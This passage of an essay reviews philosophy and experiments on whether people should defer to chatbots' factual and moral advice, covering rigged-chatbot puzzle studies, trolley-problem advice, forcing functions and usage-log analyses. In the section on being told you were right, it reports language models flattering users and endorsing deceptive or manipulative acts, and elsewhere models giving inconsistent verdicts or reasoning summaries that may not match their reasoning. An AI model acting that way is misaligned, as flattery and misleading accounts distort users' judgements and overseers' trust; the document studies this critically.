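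Howell, as Hills describes his view, is more concerned with character. He accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by being told, but he thinks a virtuous person's judgements, feelings and motives fit together. Someone who has only heard that she should help the needy may feel no urge to do so. Hills points out that people can also fail to care about a moral judgement they reached for themselves, and that accepting someone else's judgement may be the first step towards a better character.

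Neither account shows that moral deference is always wrong. Hills compares it to drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to imitate her. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should take the word of the women he knows when they tell him that certain men are sexist. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly argues that relying on moral testimony can fall short of an ideal without being bad.

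Other philosophers doubt that there is much to explain. Paulina Sliwa discusses Eleanor, who enjoys meat, realises that eating it raises moral issues, and asks somebody else instead of thinking further. According to Hills, Sliwa thinks some of the standard examples seem odd because the people in them don't know basic moral truths, such as that killing the innocent is wrong. On this view, their ignorance is disturbing, but asking someone is a good way to fix it.

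David Enoch, who also called moral deference "fishy", defended it in 2014 on the grounds that it can reduce the risk of wronging other people. If somebody else is more likely to be right about what you owe a third person, working it out for yourself puts the third person at greater risk. Suppose the chatbot were right about such questions 90% of the time and the office worker 70%. Over 100 decisions about colleagues, she would wrong about 30 of them by following her own judgement and about 10 by following the chatbot's advice. Her moral understanding would be hard to offer the extra 20 as a justification for wronging them.

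That argument is strong if the percentages are known, but for moral questions they rarely are, because no one can check the answer as they could by ringing the hotel. Researchers could test a chatbot on cases where nearly everyone agrees, but people seldom need advice about those. Hills notes that doubts about reliability also apply to one's own moral judgement, so they don't by themselves favour ignoring the adviser. But they make it hard to claim that a chatbot has the better record that would justify deferring to it.

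The office worker can also ask the chatbot why she should report her colleague, describe the innocent taxi receipt, and see whether the reason still holds. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative instead of deferential. If the reason persuades her, she no longer needs to rely on the chatbot's authority. She should still be careful, since a fluent argument can persuade people of something false.

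### What conviction would add

A reliable adviser without convictions can be worth listening to, but people often want an adviser who means what he says, has something to lose if he is wrong, and will answer for it.

Sincerity is useful because it makes an adviser's answer depend less on what the listener wants to hear. In the earlier example, when the chatbot agreed with the office worker, she was 95% likely to be right if it judged independently, but only 80% likely if it echoed her half the time. A sincere adviser wouldn't echo her. But a thermometer isn't sincere, and its reading doesn't depend on what people want either, so a chatbot could provide the same benefit without sincerity if its developers stopped it from flattering people. Sincerity also can't correct an adviser's honest mistakes.

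Having something to lose can make people more careful about the limits of what they know. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their competence, and suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for error help explain this. A chatbot faces no such consequences. But Lange points out that AI systems also don't feel the social and economic pressures that can bias human experts, although the companies that build them do. For example, an accountant who has publicly accused someone of fraud may be slow to accept a letter from the hotel that clears the accused.

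Accountability matters even when it doesn't make an answer more likely to be true. Suppose the colleague asks, "Why do you think I made that up?" If the office worker had relied on an auditor, she could send her colleague to the auditor, who would have to explain the finding or withdraw it. If she reopened her conversation with the chatbot, it might give a different explanation, or apologise and reverse its answer. A court could make the developer pay for a false accusation even if nobody thought the chatbot believed it. The money might compensate the colleague, but it wouldn't answer her question. The office worker would have to answer it herself, which she could do only if she had understood the reasons before she made the report.

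## Experiments on reasoning and factual questions with AI help

Whether the office worker should follow the chatbot depends partly on how often each of them is right. Psychologists have begun to study what people in her position do. They give volunteers questions with known answers and an AI they have secretly set up to be wrong some or all of the time, then count how many people follow its advice.

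### Puzzles with a rigged chatbot

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. The best-known question from the original test asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The right answer is five cents. Ten cents comes to mind first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Each question has a tempting wrong answer like this, so the test measures whether people check their first thought.

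Psychologists often call quick, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Shaw and Nave call AI "System 3", because people can now get an answer from reasoning that happens outside their heads. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person still uses System 2 to direct the process, from cognitive surrender, in which the person hardly uses it.

Participants typed answers to seven questions. Some had a GPT-4o chatbot beside each question, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked alone. The table shows the share of correct answers in that experiment and in the third, which added payment and feedback for some participants.

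| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and a faulty one lowered it by 14 (15 in the abstract). People opened the chat on just over half the questions. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

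The second of those figures overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, and people working alone got more than half the questions wrong. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't open it, the whole 14.3-point fall in accuracy came from the 52.8% of faulty trials on which they did. It therefore lowered accuracy on those trials by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points. So of every 80 people who repeated the chatbot's mistake, it probably misled about 27, and most of the others would have been wrong anyway.

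This also complicates the idea that the participants gave up their intuitions. When the chatbot was wrong, its answer matched the usual intuition, and people failed to deliberate. Its answer differed from that intuition only when it was right, so following it then was an improvement. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can discourage people from checking an answer. It can't show what happens when a chatbot contradicts a skilled person's sound intuition, such as that of the nurses Kahneman and Klein describe.

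Access to the chatbot made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident. Among people who consulted a faulty chatbot, those who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about three and a half times the odds of following it. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow it.

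In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On questions without the chatbot, time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Hurried people with a correct chatbot were therefore more accurate than unhurried people without one. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure made people worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. But people chose whether to use the chatbot, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

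In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of all its answers. But they still got only 45.5% of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

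Shaw and Nave then pooled the results, including those from a small online repeat of the first experiment, for a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. When people consulted a faulty chatbot, they gave its wrong answer on 73.2% of trials, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. People rejected the chatbot's answer and answered correctly on 19.7% of trials, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly on the remaining 7.1%. Payment and feedback reduced the share of trials ending in surrender to 57.9%.

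These labels describe how people were thinking, which their answers can't show. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot gave the same answer would count as having surrendered. Someone who rejected the chatbot's answer on a hunch and happened to be right would count as having offloaded.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to be right or wrong. On real questions, people can also decline to answer, and the office worker might sensibly say that she can't tell whether the 3 March receipt is false. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether an available AI answer makes people less willing to do this. (Walter Quattrociocchi also worked on the comparison of how people and models judge news sources.)

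Their five experiments involved 3,132 people and used the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They expected that little had been written online about such details, so a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

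In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using wrong answers saved from the first one. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with access to it declined 3%.

The other three experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third experiment, a reminder of these stakes appeared with every question. In the fourth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, without anyone asking for it. (These are the paper's numbers; its first experiment and the repeat are 1a and 1b.)

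| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the second experiment without money, people with AI answered more questions, but their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. So on at least 18 of every 100 questions, the AI led people to replace an answer that would have been right. Their average confidence still rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

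In the second experiment, where money was at stake, people with AI got 17% of questions right, declined 2% and got 81% wrong. A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so they lost an average of 6.4 cents per question (10 × (0.17 − 0.81)), or about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI lost only about 8 cents over the six questions. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

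Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. They found no evidence of this weakening in any of the three experiments. Money had a modest effect on how often people declined, clearest in the third experiment, and AI had a large effect whether or not money was at stake.

### When going along with an AI is reasonable

Following a source that is usually right is often sensible, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender isn't inherently irrational. Their own figures show how forgiving the arithmetic can be. If a chatbot is right on a share p of the questions, the results of the first experiment predict that people with access to it will get

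71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

per cent right. This equals the 45.8% that people managed alone when p is about 0.36. So a chatbot that was wrong on nearly two-thirds of these puzzles would still have done no harm on average, assuming that people went on using it in the same way. The actual chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it did about five points better overall than those without. That is partly because the puzzles are unusually hard for people, and partly because people could ignore the chatbot. On questions that people usually answer correctly by themselves, a chatbot would have to be much more reliable to be worth having.

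Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. I don't think this follows, because the participants got no feedback and didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to models like these would have had some reason to expect a good answer.

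Given that expectation, it was also reasonable to answer rather than decline. A right answer gained 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. People with AI who were playing for money rated their confidence at 73.5. If they meant this as a rough probability, they were right to answer, and their mistake was being so confident.

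However, the effect of money is hard to explain if people were already making the best use of what they knew. In the third and fourth experiments, money didn't improve the accuracy of people without AI, which stayed at around 27%. But it raised the accuracy of people with AI from 11% to 16% in one and from 7% to 14% in the other, though the advice was just as bad. Evidently they could have rejected some of the bad advice without the money, but didn't make the effort. It's reasonable to put little effort into a question about a cartoon turtle, but someone about to accuse a colleague of fraud would not have that excuse.

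The researchers produced the AI's errors in both sets of experiments, so the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary life. To estimate that, we would need to know how often AI is wrong on the questions people really ask, and how often those people would have been right without it. By assigning people at random, the experiments measure what happens once an AI is wrong. They don't show whether people would be more careful with a question about their own work, or after months of using the same chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, that might be mostly good, because many people who would have declined to answer would now answer correctly.

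### Whether people follow a mind or a competent machine

A common worry is that users will take chatbots that write "I believe" for thinking beings and trust them more as a result. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether people who attribute more of a mind to a chatbot also trust it more. They asked 410 American adults to rate how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as knowing, reasoning and planning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt.

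The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice that was presented as ChatGPT's but came from earlier participants, and they could change their answer. The advice was therefore right about as often as they were, at 62.5%. When it contradicted their first answer, they switched 58.3% of the time. As one would expect from equally accurate advice, their accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.7% to 63.1%.

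People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice considerably more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience took it slightly less often. Ratings of consciousness had a weak negative correlation with taking advice (r = −0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and there was strong evidence against a positive relation. Yet people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25). How much people say they trust a chatbot may therefore differ from how much they act on its advice.

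On this evidence, people asking for facts seem to respond more to signs that an AI is knowledgeable than to signs that it has feelings. Colombatto and colleagues note that this could differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion might seem more relevant.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on treating AI as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) caution that Shaw and Nave's study doesn't establish that crediting ChatGPT with intelligence causes people to follow its advice. Having found ChatGPT helpful in the past might lead people both to think it intelligent and to follow its advice. Freire and colleagues add that the study didn't test whether human-like features cause surrender.

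To test whether people's views of an AI system affect how much they rely on it, researchers have to change those views and then measure reliance. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three short videos, which shared most of their content but presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos didn't change those judgements, though they did affect trust in the models' output, among other things.

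In a follow-up with 604 people, Chen and colleagues replicated these findings and also had participants look up facts with a language model's help. People who had watched the machine video, which explained how the models generate text, were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. In the first study, that video hadn't lowered people's opinion of the models' minds. A warning that a chatbot works by predicting text may therefore be useful even if it doesn't change the user's view of its mind.

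*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), a conference poster, reports an experiment with 529 people that varied whether news stories described language models in human or computational terms. The wording made no difference to the mental capacities that readers ascribed to the models. Readers rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, but below that of adults. If these results hold up, replacing "believes" with "outputs" in news reports would do little to reduce deference to AI.

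### Making people think first

If people accept AI answers because they don't stop to think, a program could include features that make them think, which designers call cognitive forcing functions. For example, it might hide the AI's answer until the user has given her own, or ask her why the AI's answer could be wrong. Hiding the answer resembles the advice that the office worker form her own view of the receipts before asking the chatbot.

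Experiments on reducing overreliance on AI have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that making people commit to a judgement first, a kind of forcing function, reduced overreliance more reliably than explaining the AI's recommendation did. In five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. But three forcing functions failed to help 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions may even have made overreliance worse, and mentions that physicians can develop "alert fatigue".

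Committing to an answer first doesn't guarantee that people will judge independently of AI. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, all participants answered first, but they still dropped their own answer more than half the time when ChatGPT seemed to disagree.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forced reflection on longer tasks. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. Three of the five contained deliberate errors. Before giving feedback on the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second to consider what would happen if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The researchers counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as overreliance.

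According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the detailed results are weaker. People who answered those questions overrelied less than people who answered the what-if questions, but the difference was small (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that forced reflection was better than asking no questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, people who answered the questions about assumptions did worse than those who had no questions, with less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly (an odds ratio of 0.45).

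People's impressions did not help to identify the better design either. They found the what-if questions more helpful, though the group that received those questions overrelied the most. Ghosh and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Buçinca and colleagues that the designs that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating. A company that chose its safeguards by asking users which they liked might well pick less effective ones.

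Shaw and Nave's payment and feedback produced the clearest improvement in these experiments, more than doubling the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. An office could copy at least part of the feedback by having someone ring the hotels about a random sample of receipts each month and tell the office worker the results. She would gradually learn when she or the chatbot had been wrong.

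## Experiments on moral and personal advice from AI

Ringing the hotels would teach the office worker how often she is right about receipts, but not whether she should have reported her colleague. People, including professional ethicists, can agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about that. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to advise doctors from a medical ethicist's verdicts. It needed one definitive answer for each training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

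Personal questions are also hard because people's intuitions about them can reflect what they want. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot whether to move abroad with her partner, and feel dread whenever she imagines the airport. The dread may be a poor forecast of how the move would turn out, but it is also evidence of what she wants. If she sets it aside because a chatbot told her to, the decision is less clearly her own. Giving up a first guess about a fact, such as the population of Peru, doesn't involve a similar loss.

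Researchers who study moral and personal advice measure how much the advice sways people, how highly people rate it, and what they say they will do next, because they can't simply count right answers.

### Contradictory advice about a trolley

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and varying the wording. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers used three answers of each kind in an online experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023).

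Each participant read one answer and then judged one of two trolley problems. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

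The advice changed people's judgements in both versions. *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that, in the bridge version, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25% after it argued against. When the same answers were attributed to a "moral adviser", the figures were 72% and 17%. Krügel and colleagues describe the effects of the two labels as almost the same. That slightly overstates the similarity, since the gap was 55 points for the adviser and 38 for ChatGPT, a difference that only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

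When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. This figure alone doesn't prove that they were wrong, because a 38-point gap between two equal groups could arise if the advice changed the minds of only 19% of people in each, and 20% of participants said it had changed theirs.

The better evidence comes from the judgements people said they would have made without advice. The advice was randomly assigned, so if people knew how it had affected them, these judgements should have been about the same in both groups. But they differed according to the advice, and among people advised by ChatGPT, the gap was no smaller than in their actual judgements. Participants were also more likely to see an influence on others than on themselves, since only 67% thought that other people would have judged the same way without advice.

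Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense for a study of advice people have understood. But advice may have the most influence on people who remember it, so the effect across all readers could be smaller than the study found.

At least one later model has been more consistent. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that when researchers put a trolley question to GPT-4o and o1-mini 1,000 times, GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, while o1-mini answered yes 99.2%. Consistency removes one reason to distrust the advice, but o1-mini would have given almost everyone the same answer to a question on which thoughtful people disagree.

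The wording of a question can also affect the advice. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". A model biased towards "no" might give that answer to both "Should I report her?" and "Should I let this go?"

### Advice with reasons and without them

*Justification optional*, the published version of the 2025 follow-up, tested whether people change their minds because ChatGPT gives them good reasons. The 1,269 participants accepted advice that came with an argument no more readily than a bare recommendation, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human adviser. This makes ChatGPT's influence much more worrying than it would be if good reasons had persuaded them. The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, whoever gives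 it.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas in which self-interest conflicts with consideration for others. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o and attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the attribution had no detectable effect on how much the advice influenced their answers.

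The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record affects its influence. The 490 participants gave their own answer to a dilemma and then tried out an "AdviceAI", which gave half of them sensible advice and the other half nonsense. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the sensible version +38 and the nonsensical one −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Then everyone received normal advice about the original dilemma. This advice shifted participants' answers about as much whether the adviser had earlier given them sensible advice or nonsense.

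The third experiment suggests that people weren't judging the argument on its merits. All 663 participants received a recommendation to do the selfish thing. One group also got good reasons for it, a second got only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and may feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points in the selfish direction. Adding good reasons did not move them significantly further, and absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way.

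Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if it does. This resembles cognitive surrender, except that people do notice obvious nonsense. It also fits the philosophers' worry that someone can accept a moral verdict without understanding the reason for it.

A less gloomy reading of the results is that good reasons may have helped a little. The groups given good reasons and no reasons moved 8.4 points on average, so the first must have moved about 10 points and the second about 7. The researchers planned the experiment to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in final answers, or nearly 9 points here, so they could easily have missed a real advantage of 3. The reasons were also rather obvious, since anyone who has read that the laptop would fetch another $100 online already knows the main argument for selling it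 there. Reasons might matter more if they told people something new, for instance that the office worker's firm lets staff correct a mistaken claim without penalty.

### Rated as highly as an ethicist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In a study released as a preprint in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues had people compare his advice with GPT-4o's. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that 900 online raters judged the model's advice to be "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct".

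Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that the raters in this comparison had no special knowledge of ethics and that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Their own pilot study used 20 dilemmas that appeared after the release of the GPT-4 version they tested. They showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would match his style. The pilot's raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 17 ethics academics and clergy, none of whom knew which advice was whose.

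On a seven-point scale of usefulness, the ratings for Appiah and GPT-4 didn't differ significantly. When raters had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4 in 57% of cases. The figure was 59.6% for online raters, 55.5% for experts and 51.3% for students, but only the online raters' figure clearly differed from an even split. Eleven experts made these choices, too few to show whether experts prefer GPT-4.

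In the main study, with 642 people, 72.6% of those who had seen only the dilemmas said they would rather have advice from a human expert. Among those who saw both the human's and the AI's advice with the sources named, 53.2% preferred the human's. With the sources hidden, 46.3% did. Meincke and colleagues conclude that seeing good advice from an AI reduces people's aversion to it. But part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% may be due to a change in the question. The first group said whom they would want to hear from, and the others said which advice was more useful. Someone could find the AI's advice more useful and still prefer to talk to a person.

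These ratings don't show that the advice was right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a hurried rater might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time, and that the average rater is not obviously more reliable than Appiah. The ratings might also partly reflect how well the advice was written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above people's on almost every dimension. But the human answers came from undergraduates, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in reply that style explains the higher ratings.

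### Being told you were right

People may also rate advice highly because it takes their side. In a 2025 preprint on sycophantic AI, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one of them, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. People who received flattering advice became more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated this advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

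The experiments measured what people intended, and some who felt less inclined to make amends may not have owed anyone an apology. But participants had little reason for their added certainty. In an invented example, a man who has quarrelled with his sister thinks he is equally likely to have been right or wrong. A frank adviser tells people they were right in 90% of cases where they were right and 20% of cases where they were wrong. By Bayes' theorem, this adviser's approval should raise his confidence that he was right from 50% to about 82%. If a flattering adviser's rates are 90% and 80%, its approval should raise his confidence only to about 53%. Both advisers also rely on his account of the quarrel, and his sister might give a different one.

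These findings are a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge advice by how much people trust it. The man would probably rate the flattering adviser higher than the frank one and go back to it after the next quarrel. Developers who train models on such ratings can make the problem worse.

### The facsimile problem

Even advice that deserves its high ratings may not come from moral reasoning. Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate). A chatbot might recommend leniency towards a colleague because she made an honest mistake, or because advice columns usually do. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these reasons apart the facsimile problem. It matters most in unusual cases, where the usual advice may be wrong.

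They recommend tests designed to expose a facsimile. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, built one that questions the steps of a model's argument instead of marking its verdict. It works in four stages:

1. The model gives a verdict on a dilemma, and the researchers separate the reasoning before the verdict from the justification it offers afterwards.
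2. A second language model identifies the kind of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and adapts a standard set of critical questions to the case.
3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two language models score whether the answers make acceptable claims, whether the claims are relevant, and whether together they support the conclusion well enough.

If a chatbot said that the office worker should report her colleague because letting it go would encourage others to cheat, it would be arguing from consequences. It would then have to explain how likely others are to cheat, what the evidence is, and whether reporting the colleague would have other consequences that matter more.

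Henselmans and colleagues tested nine recent models on 200 dilemmas. The models generally scored well above the minimum for defending themselves, and their most common failure was not giving enough support for their conclusions. They defended their reasoning better than their justifications. Each model whose reasoning the researchers could score used a different kind of argument in its justification than in its reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. This is a reason to be careful with a chatbot's explanation of its advice, although Claude and Gemini supplied only summaries of their reasoning, which may be inaccurate.

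Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A good barrister can answer every question about a position she was paid to take, and a model that has learned from countless arguments may be able to do the same. Two of the nine models tested also scored the answers. Researchers could add a test that changes the details of the case instead of questioning the argument, for example by making the colleague's false claim an honest mistake or, separately, by changing only her name. A model that responds to moral considerations should often change its advice when the claim becomes an honest mistake, but never when only the name changes.

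In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that it is a mistake to demand the right inner process from language models. He assumes that they have no moral understanding, and proposes judging them by whether they reliably behave as a good human agent would, respond to context, accept correction and give reasons that people can assess. People can't always trace their own judgements either, as Krügel and colleagues' participants showed when they mistook a random answer for their own view. Brophy's approach seems reasonable where testers can try out the situations a system will meet, such as those on a bus route. It is less reassuring for a chatbot, because users bring it family quarrels and office disputes that no tester anticipated.

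### Advice that corrects or adds something

Human intuitions about moral questions can be biased, and some philosophers hope AI could help people overcome this. *Limitations of Computational Morality* describes the proposal that artificial advisers could make up for natural psychological limitations. It also describes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's doubt that using a clever tool improves the person who uses it. Others want an adviser that asks questions, as Socrates did, and lets the user decide.

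There is some evidence that AI can correct people's mistakes. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect had not changed significantly two months later. But conspiracy theories are factual claims that someone can check.

The evidence is more mixed for choices with no agreed right answer. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with a total of 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did. However, the advice had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately, and decisions based on negative emotions seemed harder to influence. In Landes and colleagues' second experiment, altruistic advice changed answers by an average of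 15 points and selfish advice by 22. The altruistic advice may have helped some people keep a promise they were tempted to break.

These experiments measured whether people moved towards a recommendation, so they provide little evidence about advice that adds an option. The office worker may have thought only of reporting her colleague or keeping quiet. If the chatbot suggests asking the colleague about the receipts first, she can see for herself that this would give an innocent person a chance to explain. Krügel and colleagues suggest that users ask a chatbot for alternative arguments. If the office worker asks for the best case against the option she prefers, even a chatbot that tends to agree with users would have to give her some reasons she didn't want to hear.

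## Records of real use, skill loss and surveys

For most participants in these experiments, researchers chose the dilemmas to judge and supplied the advice. Logs of ordinary conversations record what people ask a chatbot when nobody has set them a task.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations on the company's chatbot site, Claude.ai, from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In about 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%. Ethics and spirituality were among five smaller topics that made up the rest, so the two together accounted for at most about 1.4% of all the conversations kept. This figure understates how often people ask moral questions, because each conversation was counted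 only under its main topic, and "Should I report my colleague?" would probably have counted as a career question.

### Handing over the decision

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that AI was disempowering people. They define an exchange as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less authentically her own, or her actions less in keeping with her values. Deferring to the AI doesn't count by itself, and neither does losing a skill such as navigating by the stars if she can still reach her destination with GPS.

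A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers assessed each conversation's potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, the rating is mild if the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say, moderate if the user regularly has the AI decide what is right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically hands over moral judgement ("I only trust your ethical guidance"). The office worker's single question about her colleague would probably be rated mild.

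Anthropic's summary of the research gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
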